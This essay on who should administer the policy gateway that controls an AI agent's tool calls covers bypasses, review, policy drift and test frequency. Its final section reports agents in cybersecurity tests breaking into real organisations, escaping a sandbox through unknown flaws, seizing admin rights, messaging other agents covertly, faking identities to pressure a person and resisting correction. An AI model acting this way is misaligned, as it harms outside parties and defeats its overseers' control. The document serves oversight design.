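Separate requests might delay each new tool by a day or two. That delay is reasonable for a tool that can overwrite a database but excessive for one that looks up the time. The policy owner can approve classes of harmless tools in advance, as long as someone outside the agent team decides which tools belong in each class.

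### Bypasses and emergency changes

Sometimes the gateway blocks a call that the company urgently needs. For example, a full disk may have stopped orders, but the agent can't delete an old test database because its name is missing from the allowlist. Someone can delete the database by hand, change the policy, or open a bypass, which temporarily suspends the safeguard.

The 2003 edition allows bypasses but requires designers to minimise the need for them while the plant is running. An alarm or an operating procedure must alert the operator to any bypass. The procedures must also cover measures to reduce risk during maintenance or operation, including any extra steps needed while a system is bypassed. Operators must learn when they may use each bypass switch. Clause 11.8.4 adds strict conditions for forcing, in which an engineer overrides an input or output by hand. The closest equivalent to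 forcing at a gateway is setting the gateway's answer to "allow".

For temporary changes in general, the Joint Research Centre recommends a precise time limit, fresh approval for any extension, and a formal check that the plant has returned to its earlier condition. A gateway could follow these rules:

- An agent engineer may request a bypass, but the policy owner on call opens it. The agent can do neither.
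- The bypass covers one tool, one database and one task.
- The gateway closes it automatically after a fixed period, such as an hour.
- A compensating measure is in place before the bypass opens.
- Afterwards, someone outside the agent team sends a forbidden call to confirm that the gateway refuses it again.

A compensating measure has to work while the gateway is not working. A person could approve each deletion, or an engineer could make a fresh backup and confirm that it restores. The simplest measure is often to pause the agent and have a person do the job, because a paused agent makes no forbidden attempts. Grone quotes a requirement in the 2016 edition to monitor failures of equipment used in compensating measures, which is a good reason not to rely on an untested backup.

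If demands arrive at random, a company that claims a PFD of 0.01 can bypass the gateway for at most 3.65 days a year, even if the gateway never fails otherwise. Twelve four-hour bypasses would use more than half of that time.

Counting the hours of bypass can understate the risk, because forbidden attempts and bypasses may have the same cause. A full disk, for example, prompts engineers to open bypasses and the agent to look for things to delete. If one forbidden attempt in ten falls within a bypass, the risk reduction factor drops from 100 to 9, just as it does when a shared error causes one attempt in ten.

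Supposedly temporary exemptions are worse because they have no end. Suppose the agent team obtains a week's exemption for a migration job and renews it every week for a year. If the exempt job produces 5% of the forbidden attempts, the factor can't exceed 20. By renewing the exemption, the agent team also decides where the gateway applies, so the company can no longer claim that the gateway is independent for that job, no matter who holds the login.

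The Joint Research Centre's remedy is to limit the number of extensions, after which the company must either reverse the change or treat it as permanent and document it. For a gateway, the limit could be two extensions, followed by the full clause 17 procedure. If the policy owner won't approve the exemption as a permanent rule, the agent team has to find another way to run the job.

Clause 17.2.4 has no exception for emergencies, and modification may not begin without proper authorisation, so companies have to make authorisation fast. The Joint Research Centre advises sites to identify and evaluate possible emergency changes in advance. The invented company could let anyone on call suspend the agent or block all deletions immediately, but require the policy owner's approval for any emergency edit that relaxes a rule. Each such edit would expire the next working day unless it had passed the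 normal review. Emergency blocks also need a later review, because refusing every deletion when the disk is full could stop the database.

### How well second-person review works

These procedures depend heavily on one person noticing problems in another person's change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) measures how code review changed at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

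The number of pull requests roughly tripled from its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
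| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read the changes carefully before approving them silently, so the figures don't prove that they stopped paying attention, but they do mean that meeting a one-approval rule is weak evidence of a close review.

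He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change even fell slightly, although they warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and maintenance problems. It would be even less useful for gateway policies, because an edit that makes a rule too strict stops the agent's work and is reversed by an engineer the same day, while nobody has a reason to reverse one that makes a rule too loose until the agent makes a call that the policy should have blocked.

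For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Reviewers need to give a gateway policy this kind of attention, because the rule for "restore" was correctly written but rested on a false belief.

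The same developers reported that pull requests had become larger and more numerous, and that their authors took less responsibility for them. According to Newman and colleagues, this can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The answers are perceptions, and only 9% of those invited took part, but the answers are consistent with the activity that He and colleagues measured.

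Neither study measured how often reviewers catch a dangerous change, and neither examined configuration changes separately. A company could measure its own reviewers' catch rate by having an outsider submit twenty harmful policy edits over a year, with a block in the pipeline to stop any that a reviewer approves. Even if the reviewers caught all twenty, their true miss rate could be as high as 14%, the same uncertainty as after twenty stopped attempts at the gateway. A company therefore has very little evidence for assuming that its reviewers catch 99% of dangerous edits.

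The studies support keeping policy edits out of the general queue. Developers in the survey rated three strategies as most helpful: organisational support for review, more checking by authors before submission, and directing reviewers to the most important matters. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. Edits that relax a gateway policy should require human review. A program that compares the old and new policies can flag these edits, so that the policy owner spends time on the few changes that matter.

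### Agents that change every day

An agent team may object that a chemical plant's procedure is far too slow for its work. The team might revise the agent's instructions every day, and a change that now takes an afternoon would need a month of meetings. If so, people would probably avoid the procedure, and changes would be neither fast nor controlled.

Keeping the agent configuration separate from the gateway policy means that clause 17's full procedure applies only to the gateway. Under the note, a change to the agent needs only a check of whether it affects demands, and for most edits this can be done overnight with an automated set of simulated tasks.

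Process safety also exempts some changes from review. Clause 5.2.6.2.2 exempts replacement in kind, meaning like for like, as does the US hazardous chemicals regulation quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*. The Joint Research Centre also excludes control system changes within predefined parameters, such as a temperature change within a set range.

The agent team could have a similar range. It might reword instructions freely as long as the model, tools and credentials stay the same and the number of forbidden attempts in simulation stays below the policy owner's limit. A new model version is outside that range, even if the vendor calls it a minor update, because only an identical part counts as a replacement in kind. Where the vendor allows it, the team should specify an exact model version in the configuration so that the model can't be upgraded without notice.

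The limit has to apply to changes from the agent the company originally assessed, not from the previous day's version. If each daily edit raised the rate of forbidden attempts by 1%, no day-to-day comparison would look alarming, but after 250 working days the rate would be twelve times as high.

Suppose the team makes 250 changes a year and 230 stay within the range. If the other 20 take the policy owner half a day each, the procedure takes ten working days a year. These figures are invented, but the time required probably depends mostly on how well the company defines the range. Defining it too broadly is dangerous because, according to the Joint Research Centre, failure to recognise a safety-relevant change is a primary cause of many accidents.

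The objection is stronger if the gateway policy itself needs daily edits, but that may mean the policy describes the agent's current tasks instead of the losses the company wants to prevent. The finance department still needs to keep its invoices when the agent gets a new tool. A small set of rules based on such needs can go through the full procedure a few times a year, while the agent team adjusts narrower rules within them as often as it likes. If the company can't write such rules and must relax the policy every day without review, it can still use the gateway, but it should not claim a risk reduction factor of 100 for it.

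## How gateway policy drifts from what was approved

Careful approval of each change does not guarantee that the gateway still gives the protection the company approved. Policy drift is the growing gap between the two. At the invented company, it could take four forms:

- Exceptions accumulate in the policy text.
- The running policy differs from the approved file.
- A tool keeps its name but does something new.
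- The agent gains a tool or network route that does not pass through the gateway.

Each needs a different method of detection, and separate administration helps with some of them much more than with others.

### Exceptions that accumulate in the policy

Suppose that in March, the policy owner lets a month-end job delete any table in the finance database whose name begins with "tmp", because the job creates such tables as scratch space. In August, the policy owner lets a reporting agent save tables in the same database under any name. In November, the reporting agent saves an analyst's forecast as "tmp_forecast", and the month-end job deletes it. Each exception was reasonable and passed review, but nobody had considered them together.

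Network firewalls have had this problem for decades. Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, checked 84 rule sets that companies were using between 2003 and 2005 for 36 types of error. In 42% of the rule sets, outsiders could reach Microsoft networking services that internet worms often exploited. More than 60% had a rule that let some machines send any kind of traffic to any destination.

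More complex rule sets had more errors. For one of the two vendors, Wool measured complexity as the number of rules times the number of network connections, plus the number of machines and groups that the rules can refer to. Across both vendors, a tenfold increase in complexity went with about eight more types of error. Each rule set was examined at a single point in time, so the data don't show that errors appeared as exceptions accumulated. The companies had sought an audit of their firewalls, so the sample probably includes a disproportionate number of badly configured ones. But Wool had found the same relationship in an earlier survey of 37 rule sets, published in 2004.

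That earlier survey also found slightly fewer errors in newer firewall software, but the later one did not. Wool attributes this to what each survey counted. The first included several options whose defaults the vendor had improved, while the second counted only rules that people had written themselves. Gateway vendors can similarly make refusal the default, but better software will not necessarily help customers write better exceptions.

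Later researchers tried to analyse the rules mathematically. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) still describes rule-set errors as a well-studied but unsolved problem, and presents a verified tool for analysing Linux firewalls. The tool's results cover every possible packet, not just those sent in a test.

The policy owner could use a similar program to list every combination of agent, tool and table that the whole policy permits. Before approving the August exception, the owner would see that one agent could create tables that another could delete. Someone would still have to recognise the danger, which is easier if the list is short. Wool recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one, and a company could likewise give each agent its own short policy. It could also remove exceptions that nobody has used for three months.

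When the team that runs the agents also administers the gateway, exceptions are more likely to accumulate, because the team whose work is blocked can grant itself an exception. The exceptions are also harder to notice, because the team remembers why it needed each one and none of them looks strange. A separate policy owner has to ask for the reason behind each exception and can ask again a year later.

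### A running policy that differs from the approved file

One night, an engineer uses the gateway's console to let the agent delete a database called "orders_2023", because a full disk has stopped new orders. The engineer means to remove the permission in the morning but forgets. The approved policy in the repository is unchanged, so anyone who reviews it finds nothing wrong.

Cloud engineers call this configuration drift. *RIVA* (2026) attributes it to manual fixes, emergency interventions, automatic scaling, and set-up faults that omit a setting without reporting an error. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with a major cloud provider, where engineers bypass the approved files during incidents, performance tuning and debugging because a console is faster.

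Reliable figures on how often gateway policy drifts from what was approved are scarce. According to a 2024 Firefly report cited in *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026), two-thirds of organisations experience drift every week. Firefly sells software for managing drift, and its figure covers cloud settings in general, most of which are unrelated to safeguards.

Software can find and reverse many of these differences automatically, a process called reconciliation. Yang and colleagues describe how Terraform, the most widely used program of this kind, does it:

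1. Engineers describe the set-up they want in files.
2. Terraform creates the cloud resources and keeps a record of them.
3. When an engineer asks for a plan, Terraform compares the files with the current state of those resources and lists the actions that would make them match.
4. When the engineer applies the plan, Terraform carries out those actions, which reverses changes that people made elsewhere.

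A company can also automate the comparison. In the platform that Huang and colleagues propose, a program called Argo CD watches the repository and applies updates. If the invented company compared its gateway with the approved file every hour and reversed any differences, the permission to delete "orders_2023" would last an hour at most.

A comparison of the running gateway with what was approved has to cover the enforcement mode, exemption lists and software version as well as the policy text, because a gateway in log-only mode can hold exactly the approved rules without enforcing them.

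Frequent comparisons of a whole cloud account produce many alerts about harmless differences. Bhagvanthakur tested a filter called tfdrift by making 62 changes in a test environment with 847 cloud resources. Showing only the changes that the filter rated high or critical cut the alerts to 17 but hid one of the eight security changes. The paper reports that the filter kept 94% of the security changes, but seven out of eight is 87.5%. With so few security changes, the result is only a rough indication. A single gateway probably has few enough settings for the policy owner to review every difference without a filter.

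Reconciliation can also work in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues built a system that reads the cloud provider's audit logs and edits the approved files to match what engineers did. It produced a correct edit on the first attempt in about 80% of 372 artificial cases. This is useful when the engineer's change was right. For a gateway, it could turn a forgotten emergency permission into approved policy, so the policy owner would have to approve each edit as if it were a new request.

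If the agent team runs the gateway, its engineers are more likely to use the console for a quick fix. If the team also runs the reconciliation program, an engineer may pause it so that it doesn't undo the fix, and the alert will go to a colleague who already knows about the change and sees no problem. The policy owner should therefore run the comparison between the live and approved policies and receive the alerts. An auditor can repeat the comparison with read-only access to the gateway.

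### A tool that changes behind the same name

Suppose the gateway lets the agent call "export_table", which copies a table to a file. The tool's supplier then releases a version that deletes the table after copying it, unless the caller asks it not to. The gateway's rule contains only the tool's name, so the gateway keeps allowing the call. The agent's nightly exports now delete the tables, even though the running policy still matches the approved one.

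According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, current clients (the software that connects agents to tools) do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. *ETDI* (2025) reports that clients typically don't check the full definition again once a user has approved the tool.

Four studies indicate how often tools and their descriptions change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of servers in the public MCP registry, a catalogue from which people install tools. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed entries in the same registry for 89 days. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the tools themselves across published software versions. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly sent identical calls to working tools and compared the responses.

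| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 servers with more than one published version | 51.1% changed their description, packages or network addresses; 40.6% changed a meaning or destination while their identifiers stayed the same |
| Bharti | 19,099 servers | 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days; 3.3% changed their description |
| Liu and colleagues | 515 servers with 9,273 versions | By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated 22.1% |
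| Chen and colleagues | 59 tools on 16 servers, over 77 days | 7 tools responded differently although the recorded server versions had not changed |

Kraishan's percentages are higher than Bharti's partly because Kraishan counts only servers with several versions and covers a period of up to eleven months. Neither Kraishan nor Bharti could observe what the tools do, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A changed description may just be a corrected typo. Kraishan also found that 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

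Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring function, but their seven cases are mostly harmless. Three tools belong to a weather service, whose answers should change. Three more changed only the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation, apparently because it brought in a different version of an underlying library. The seventh, which recommends documentation, differed slightly after a day and completely after 55 days. These cases show that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version number is fixed, but they are weak evidence that tools often become dangerous.

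Chen and colleagues did not count one case that may be more relevant to gateways. After someone renamed a folder on the host computer, a file server began listing a second directory among those it was allowed to access, although nobody had changed the server or its settings. The new entry was only the target of a link to the original directory, so it was probably harmless, but a policy owner who had approved access to one directory would want to know about it.

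A gateway can detect some of these changes by storing a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval and refusing calls if the definition changes. This would catch the new version of "export_table" if the supplier documented the deletion in the definition, but not if only the code changed. Chen and colleagues' method can catch changes in the code. The policy owner records how the approved tool responds to a set of test calls, and later repeats the calls on a copy with dummy data.

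Shared administration doesn't make outside suppliers change their tools more often, but it can affect who notices and when. The agent team reads release notes and may well learn about the deletion first, but if it also runs the gateway, it has no one else to tell. A separate policy owner may never read them, and could notice the deletion later than the agent team would have. Separation therefore helps with this kind of drift only if the gateway blocks a changed tool until the policy owner has looked at it.

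### Tools and routes that avoid the gateway

The agent team gives the agent a tool that runs short scripts to draw charts. The tool runs on the agent's own server, where an old settings file contains a database password. One script uses the password to connect directly to the database and empties a table. The gateway never receives a call, so its log shows no problem.

Agents appear to be acquiring more tools. Liu and colleagues report that the average number of tools per server rose from version to version, and Kraishan found that 10.4% of servers with several versions had added a remote address. Neither study measured how many of these additions avoided a gateway or how individual agents' permissions grew. Measuring that would probably require companies' internal records.

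Reconciliation is weak here because it compares only what is in the approved files, and the chart tool and the forgotten password are in none of them. Yang and colleagues explain that Terraform can detect changes to resources it manages but can't discover resources created without it. The cloud provider's audit log may help because it records infrastructure changes however engineers make them, but it may not record an old password in a file.

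The company can look for such routes from both ends:

- The finance department compares the database's own log with the gateway's. Any deletion that matches neither a permitted call nor a known person's work needs an explanation.
- A tester runs a script on the agent's server and tries to connect directly to the database. The attempt should fail.

Huang and colleagues' design prevents many of these cases with network rules that let only the tool gateway reach outside systems. Under these rules, the chart script would fail to connect, and its author would have to ask for access.

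Shared administration makes unguarded routes more likely if the agent team also controls the network rule, because the team can then add both a tool and a direct connection for it. It also makes these routes harder to notice, because a team that monitors its agent through the gateway's log has no record of calls that bypass the gateway and may take the absence of forbidden calls in the log as evidence that everything works.

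### How often to test the gateway

A fault that lets forbidden calls through can stay hidden until the agent makes such a call. Process engineers look for hidden faults with proof tests, which exercise a safeguard at regular intervals. The time between tests limits the risk reduction a company can claim.

Let r be the number of dangerous faults that arise in a year, and T the time between tests in years. Assume that each test finds every fault and that someone repairs it at once. Immediately after a test, the gateway has no dangerous faults. After a time t, the chance that at least one has appeared is 1 − e^(−rt), which is close to rt when rt is small. The chance therefore rises from zero to about rT just before the next test, and its average over the interval is about half of that:

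average PFD ≈ rT/2

If rT is larger, the exact average is

average PFD = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

Suppose the invented company makes 200 changes a year to its policy, tools and network routes, and one in 500 is dangerous but still passes review. Then r = 200/500 = 0.4 dangerous faults a year, or two every five years. The table uses the exact formula and the original two forbidden attempts a year.

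| Time between complete tests | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor | Production deletions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.18 | 6 | 0.35 |
| Three months | 0.05 | 21 | 0.10 |
| One month | 0.016 | 61 | 0.03 |
| One week | 0.004 | 260 | 0.008 |

With yearly tests, the gateway reduces risk by less than a factor of 10, even though 499 out of 500 changes are harmless. To keep the PFD at 0.01, the company needs a complete test about every 18 days, and more often if the gateway can also fail for other reasons.

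At least some of the test calls have to go to the running gateway, because a test copy loaded from the approved file won't contain the forgotten permission for "orders_2023" or the log-only setting. To do this safely, the tester can create an empty decoy database, protect it with the same rules as the production databases, and try to delete it. This tests whether the gateway enforces those rules, but not whether they omit a real database. To check that, the tester can load the running policy's rules and database list into a copy of the gateway and test a delete call for every production database there.

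The formula is probably pessimistic because it treats every dangerous fault as a complete failure of the gateway. Most of these faults will expose only one tool or database, so they add less to the probability of failure on demand (PFD), unless the agent's instructions contain the same mistake.

The formula also assumes that faults arrive singly and at random, which can be misleading. In Bharti's data, about 1.5% of registry entries changed on a typical day. Compounding that rate predicts that 36% would change within 30 days, but only about 12% did, because the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes. Dangerous edits may be clustered too. If four came in one afternoon and no others came in ten years, r would still average 0.4, but with yearly tests the gateway would be faulty for at most one year in ten.

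### Tests that the policy's authors write

The assumption that each test finds every fault is the hardest to justify. Let C be the test coverage, meaning the share of dangerous faults that the regular tests are able to find. The remaining faults wait for some other check, such as an outside review. If the regular tests take place every T₁ years and the outside review every T₂ years, then

average PFD ≈ C × rT₁/2 + (1 − C) × rT₂/2

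Suppose the people who write the policy also write its tests, the tests can find 80% of the faults, and the company has an outside review every two years. With weekly tests, the faults that the tests can find contribute 0.8 × 0.4 × (1/52) / 2, or about 0.003, to the gateway's PFD. The faults they can't find contribute 0.2 × 0.4 × 2 / 2 = 0.08. The total PFD is therefore about 0.08 and the risk reduction factor about 12, compared with 260 if the weekly tests could find every fault.

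Running the same tests every day would barely help, because the 0.08 comes entirely from faults that those tests can't find. If an outsider's new tests raised the coverage to 95%, the PFD would fall to about 0.024 and the factor would rise to about 42. The company could instead keep the old tests and have the outside review every nine weeks. That would lower the PFD to 0.01, but would probably cost far more than writing better tests once.

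The 80% shouldn't be read as a measurement, but Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that repeated tests can miss the same fault. They gave an agent 16 tasks and replaced some of its tools with altered versions under the same names. Without a check, the agent received wrong values in 15 of the tasks. With a check that sent up to 512 test calls to a tool, it still received wrong values in nine.

In the first of three runs, all 20 wrong values that got past the check came from two tools. One calculates a property of data stored under a given name. The automatic tests invented names that didn't exist, so both the original and the altered tool returned a message that there was no such data. No number of such tests would have revealed the difference. Someone who knew how people use the tool would have stored some data first.

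When a gateway policy's author lacks knowledge, it is usually about the company's data, as it was with "customers_copy". The author is still the best person to write some tests, such as a check that a complicated rule works as intended. But someone else should write the tests of what the policy must prevent, starting from the losses that each department can't accept and trying to cause them with every tool the agent has.

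An outside tester also needs to know what the gateway should protect. Wool examined the firewalls as an external auditor who didn't know what each company needed, so he could count only violations of general good practice. He warns that the real protection may be worse than his results suggest. A tester with a generic checklist would find a gateway rule that allows everything, but would miss the mistaken rule for the "archive" schema. The tester needs a list of protected data from someone other than the policy's author and permission to send calls to the gateway, but not administrative access to it.

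### An approved policy that no longer fits the agent

Reconciliation makes the running gateway match the approved policy, whether or not that policy is still suitable. Suppose the company approved a rule that lets the agent delete up to 1,000 customer records per call when customers ask for their data to be erased. At the time, the agent made about ten such calls a night, so if every call was wrong, the company could lose up to about 10,000 records. It could restore them from a backup before the office opened.

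A year later, the agent team runs many copies of the agent at once, which together make 5,000 calls a night. They could now delete five million records before anyone arrives at work. The rule, tool and route haven't changed, so every automatic comparison passes. A test that tries to delete 1,001 records in one call also passes, because the gateway correctly refuses the call. The policy owner approved the limit of 1,000 records per call assuming the agent would make only a few calls, but nobody included that assumption in the policy.

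If the policy owner writes the assumptions down, a program can check some of them. For this rule, the owner might write that the agent makes no more than 20 deletion calls a night, that it runs as a single copy, and that the backup takes less than four hours to restore. Every day, the program could check the first two against the gateway's log and the agent configuration, and alert the policy owner if either was no longer true. To check the third, a person has to restore a backup from time to time and measure how long it takes.

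Other assumptions, such as that a table contains only scratch data, are harder to check automatically. The policy owner can ask the department that uses the table to confirm this every six months, and let the permission expire if the department doesn't reply.

The agent team will usually be the first to know that the agent's work has grown, but it may see the growth only as a success. If the team also owns the policy, nobody else has a reason to ask whether the old limit still makes sense. A separate policy owner has a reason to ask but may not know about the growth, so the daily alert should go directly to that owner, and the agent team should not be able to change the figures that trigger it.

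## Agent containment failures of 2025 and 2026, and who had set the boundary

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic has run such tests since February 2025. Testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so they rely on the boundary around the test to keep the agent away from real systems.

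The boundary was usually a network restriction or a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs the agent's commands. Both have a similar purpose to a gateway, though neither examines each tool call, so the same questions apply: who configured the agent, who configured the boundary, who had checked it, and what failed. The answers come mostly from the companies involved, which have an interest in how their failures look.

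### Anthropic and a contractor's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had written the prompt, which described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Irregular, a start-up that tests models for several developers, ran the environment. Neither company knew that the machines in it had internet access. The models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise and broke in with basic techniques.

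This arrangement was close to separate administration, because one company configured the agent and another ran the boundary. (Anthropic does not say whether its own staff could change Irregular's network settings.) The separation didn't help because both companies believed the connection was closed. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between them, but does not explain what each expected the other to do.

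The false belief left nothing in place to stop the attacks and may also have made them more likely. A model told that it has no internet access has good reason to treat every system it finds as simulated, and Anthropic thinks a prompt that acknowledged the connection might have changed the models' behaviour. The mistake in the "customers_copy" case had the same two effects, but one team made it, rather than two companies.

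Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the first run would probably have exposed the open connection. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating all internet access paths, live monitoring, and reviewing transcripts and network logs more closely could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It does not say which company should have validated the paths. When two organisations share responsibility for a boundary, each may assume that the other has tested it. Separate administration can create this problem if nobody assigns the test.

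Anthropic started its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents. By July 24, Anthropic had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar objects that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The speed of the search supports this criticism, since the evidence was already in the transcripts and a routine search could have found the first incident months earlier.

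### One test environment and several developers

Irregular's environment also failed for other customers. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on July 29 of a test in which OpenAI models had reached the internet and broken into a real website. The site happened to have the same name as the test's fictional target. One of Anthropic's incidents involved a similar coincidence, so the two companies may have used the same scenario.

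Meta disclosed a break-in on August 5, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and a spokesperson for Irregular attributed it to the problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* quotes Meta as saying it learned of the incident from Irregular. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. The Associated Press account does not specify whether the same misconfiguration was responsible or who had checked the environment.

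It is also unclear who wrote the agents' instructions in the OpenAI, Meta and Google tests. If Irregular both wrote them and ran the network, those tests had no separate administration. As an outside company, Irregular is separate from the models' developers, but the criterion concerns separation from the people who configure the agent for the task.

Irregular's environment was a common cause of failure for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All three had the same open connection, so none could safely take reassurance from the others' use of the same contractor. Companies that buy one vendor's hosted gateway could face a similar problem. But a shared supplier does make it easier to spread a warning. Anthropic told Irregular about its own incidents on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later.

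According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular emphasised that the failures did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated attack. That offers some reassurance about its technology, but not about its administration. A wrong setting is a fault that a customer could have found by testing the environment, without access to Irregular's accounts.

### Internet access that the tester allowed

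In an evaluation that began on July 25, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. It wanted them to download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The task prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but did not specify how they could use the internet.

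AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real accounts and services outside the simulated network. The others involved models from another developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's testing.

AISI was independent of both developers, but it ran the test and decided how much network access the agents had. OpenAI did not say in its account whether different people at AISI did these two jobs. More separation between the jobs would probably have made little difference, because nothing on the network appears to have enforced the rule against using outside systems. AISI could have enforced it with a gateway that allowed only downloads from a few approved sites. With such a gateway, it would have mattered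 who could add sites to the list.

AISI noticed its failure much sooner than Anthropic and Irregular noticed theirs. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the evaluation began, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

Anthropic later reviewed a case in which Mythos 5, during an AISI test, had created fake identities to pressure a real person to approve malicious software. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found it very difficult to divert the model once the attack had begun, even by telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Correcting an agent during a task is therefore a poor substitute for a boundary that blocks its actions.

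### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a containment failure in which OpenAI had configured the agents, the sandbox and the network. In July 2026, the company was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, some of which may have had no known solution. OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but does not say who did so or whether they were independent of the people running the ExploitGym tests.

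The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a package service that supplied software to the sandbox. Between July 11 and 13, while looking for answers to their tasks, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents escaped through undiscovered flaws in the package service's software. A separate team running the service would have used the same software, with the same flaws. Separate administration reduces shared mistakes, but it does not make the boundary's software more secure. A second barrier that did not depend on the package service would have been better protection.

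The agents also obtained administrator rights over the package service and, later, over one of OpenAI's computing clusters. A reviewer who had traced administrative access beforehand would not have found the agents among the administrators, because nobody had given them those rights. Tracing shows what each account can do when the software works as designed, so it can't rule out that an agent will take over the boundary through an unknown flaw.

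Separate administration might have helped more in the weeks before the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents in the package service, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders link the activity to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
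| July 4 | Heavy agent activity makes the package service unavailable |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI takes the service offline, blocks known weaknesses and rebuilds it |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity; it stops the ExploitGym tests and links the agents to the break-in |

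Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Someone who owned the boundary and had no stake in the test results might have stopped the run on June 27, and might have refused to let testing resume on July 7 until OpenAI understood how the agents had been using the service. This is uncertain because OpenAI does not say which team the on-call staff belonged to or who approved the restart.

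A separate owner of the boundary would have needed information about the agents' messages to each other as well as the authority to stop the tests. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the messages' significance, although an internal team had seen some of that activity in May. Similarly, a separate policy owner needs to know when an agent's workload grows.

### Safeguards run by other organisations

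Some safeguards that worked belonged to organisations that had no part in configuring the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. Anthropic disclosed another case on October 9, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to the Associated Press, the tip ended up as spam and never reached the police.

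The people who ran these safeguards knew nothing about the test, so they could hardly have shared a mistaken assumption about it. That made their safeguards more independent than any that a second team at the developer could run, but it did not make them reliable, since even a completely independent safeguard can have a high probability of failure on demand (PFD). The malicious package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

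### What the organisations changed

OpenAI made the most detailed changes to its boundaries. It is putting two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster, and adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. Its technical report recommends several independent controls for each security objective, so that an intruder has to defeat all of them. Two layers with the same administrators could fit that description but still share a wrong setting.

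OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. On June 27, the run continued after a severe alert because staff did not think stopping it was necessary. For the most severe alerts, including any of that kind, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's internal safety leaders reviewed its corrective measures, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period excludes the May observations and the June 27 advice, which are the most relevant to whether a separate owner would have acted sooner.

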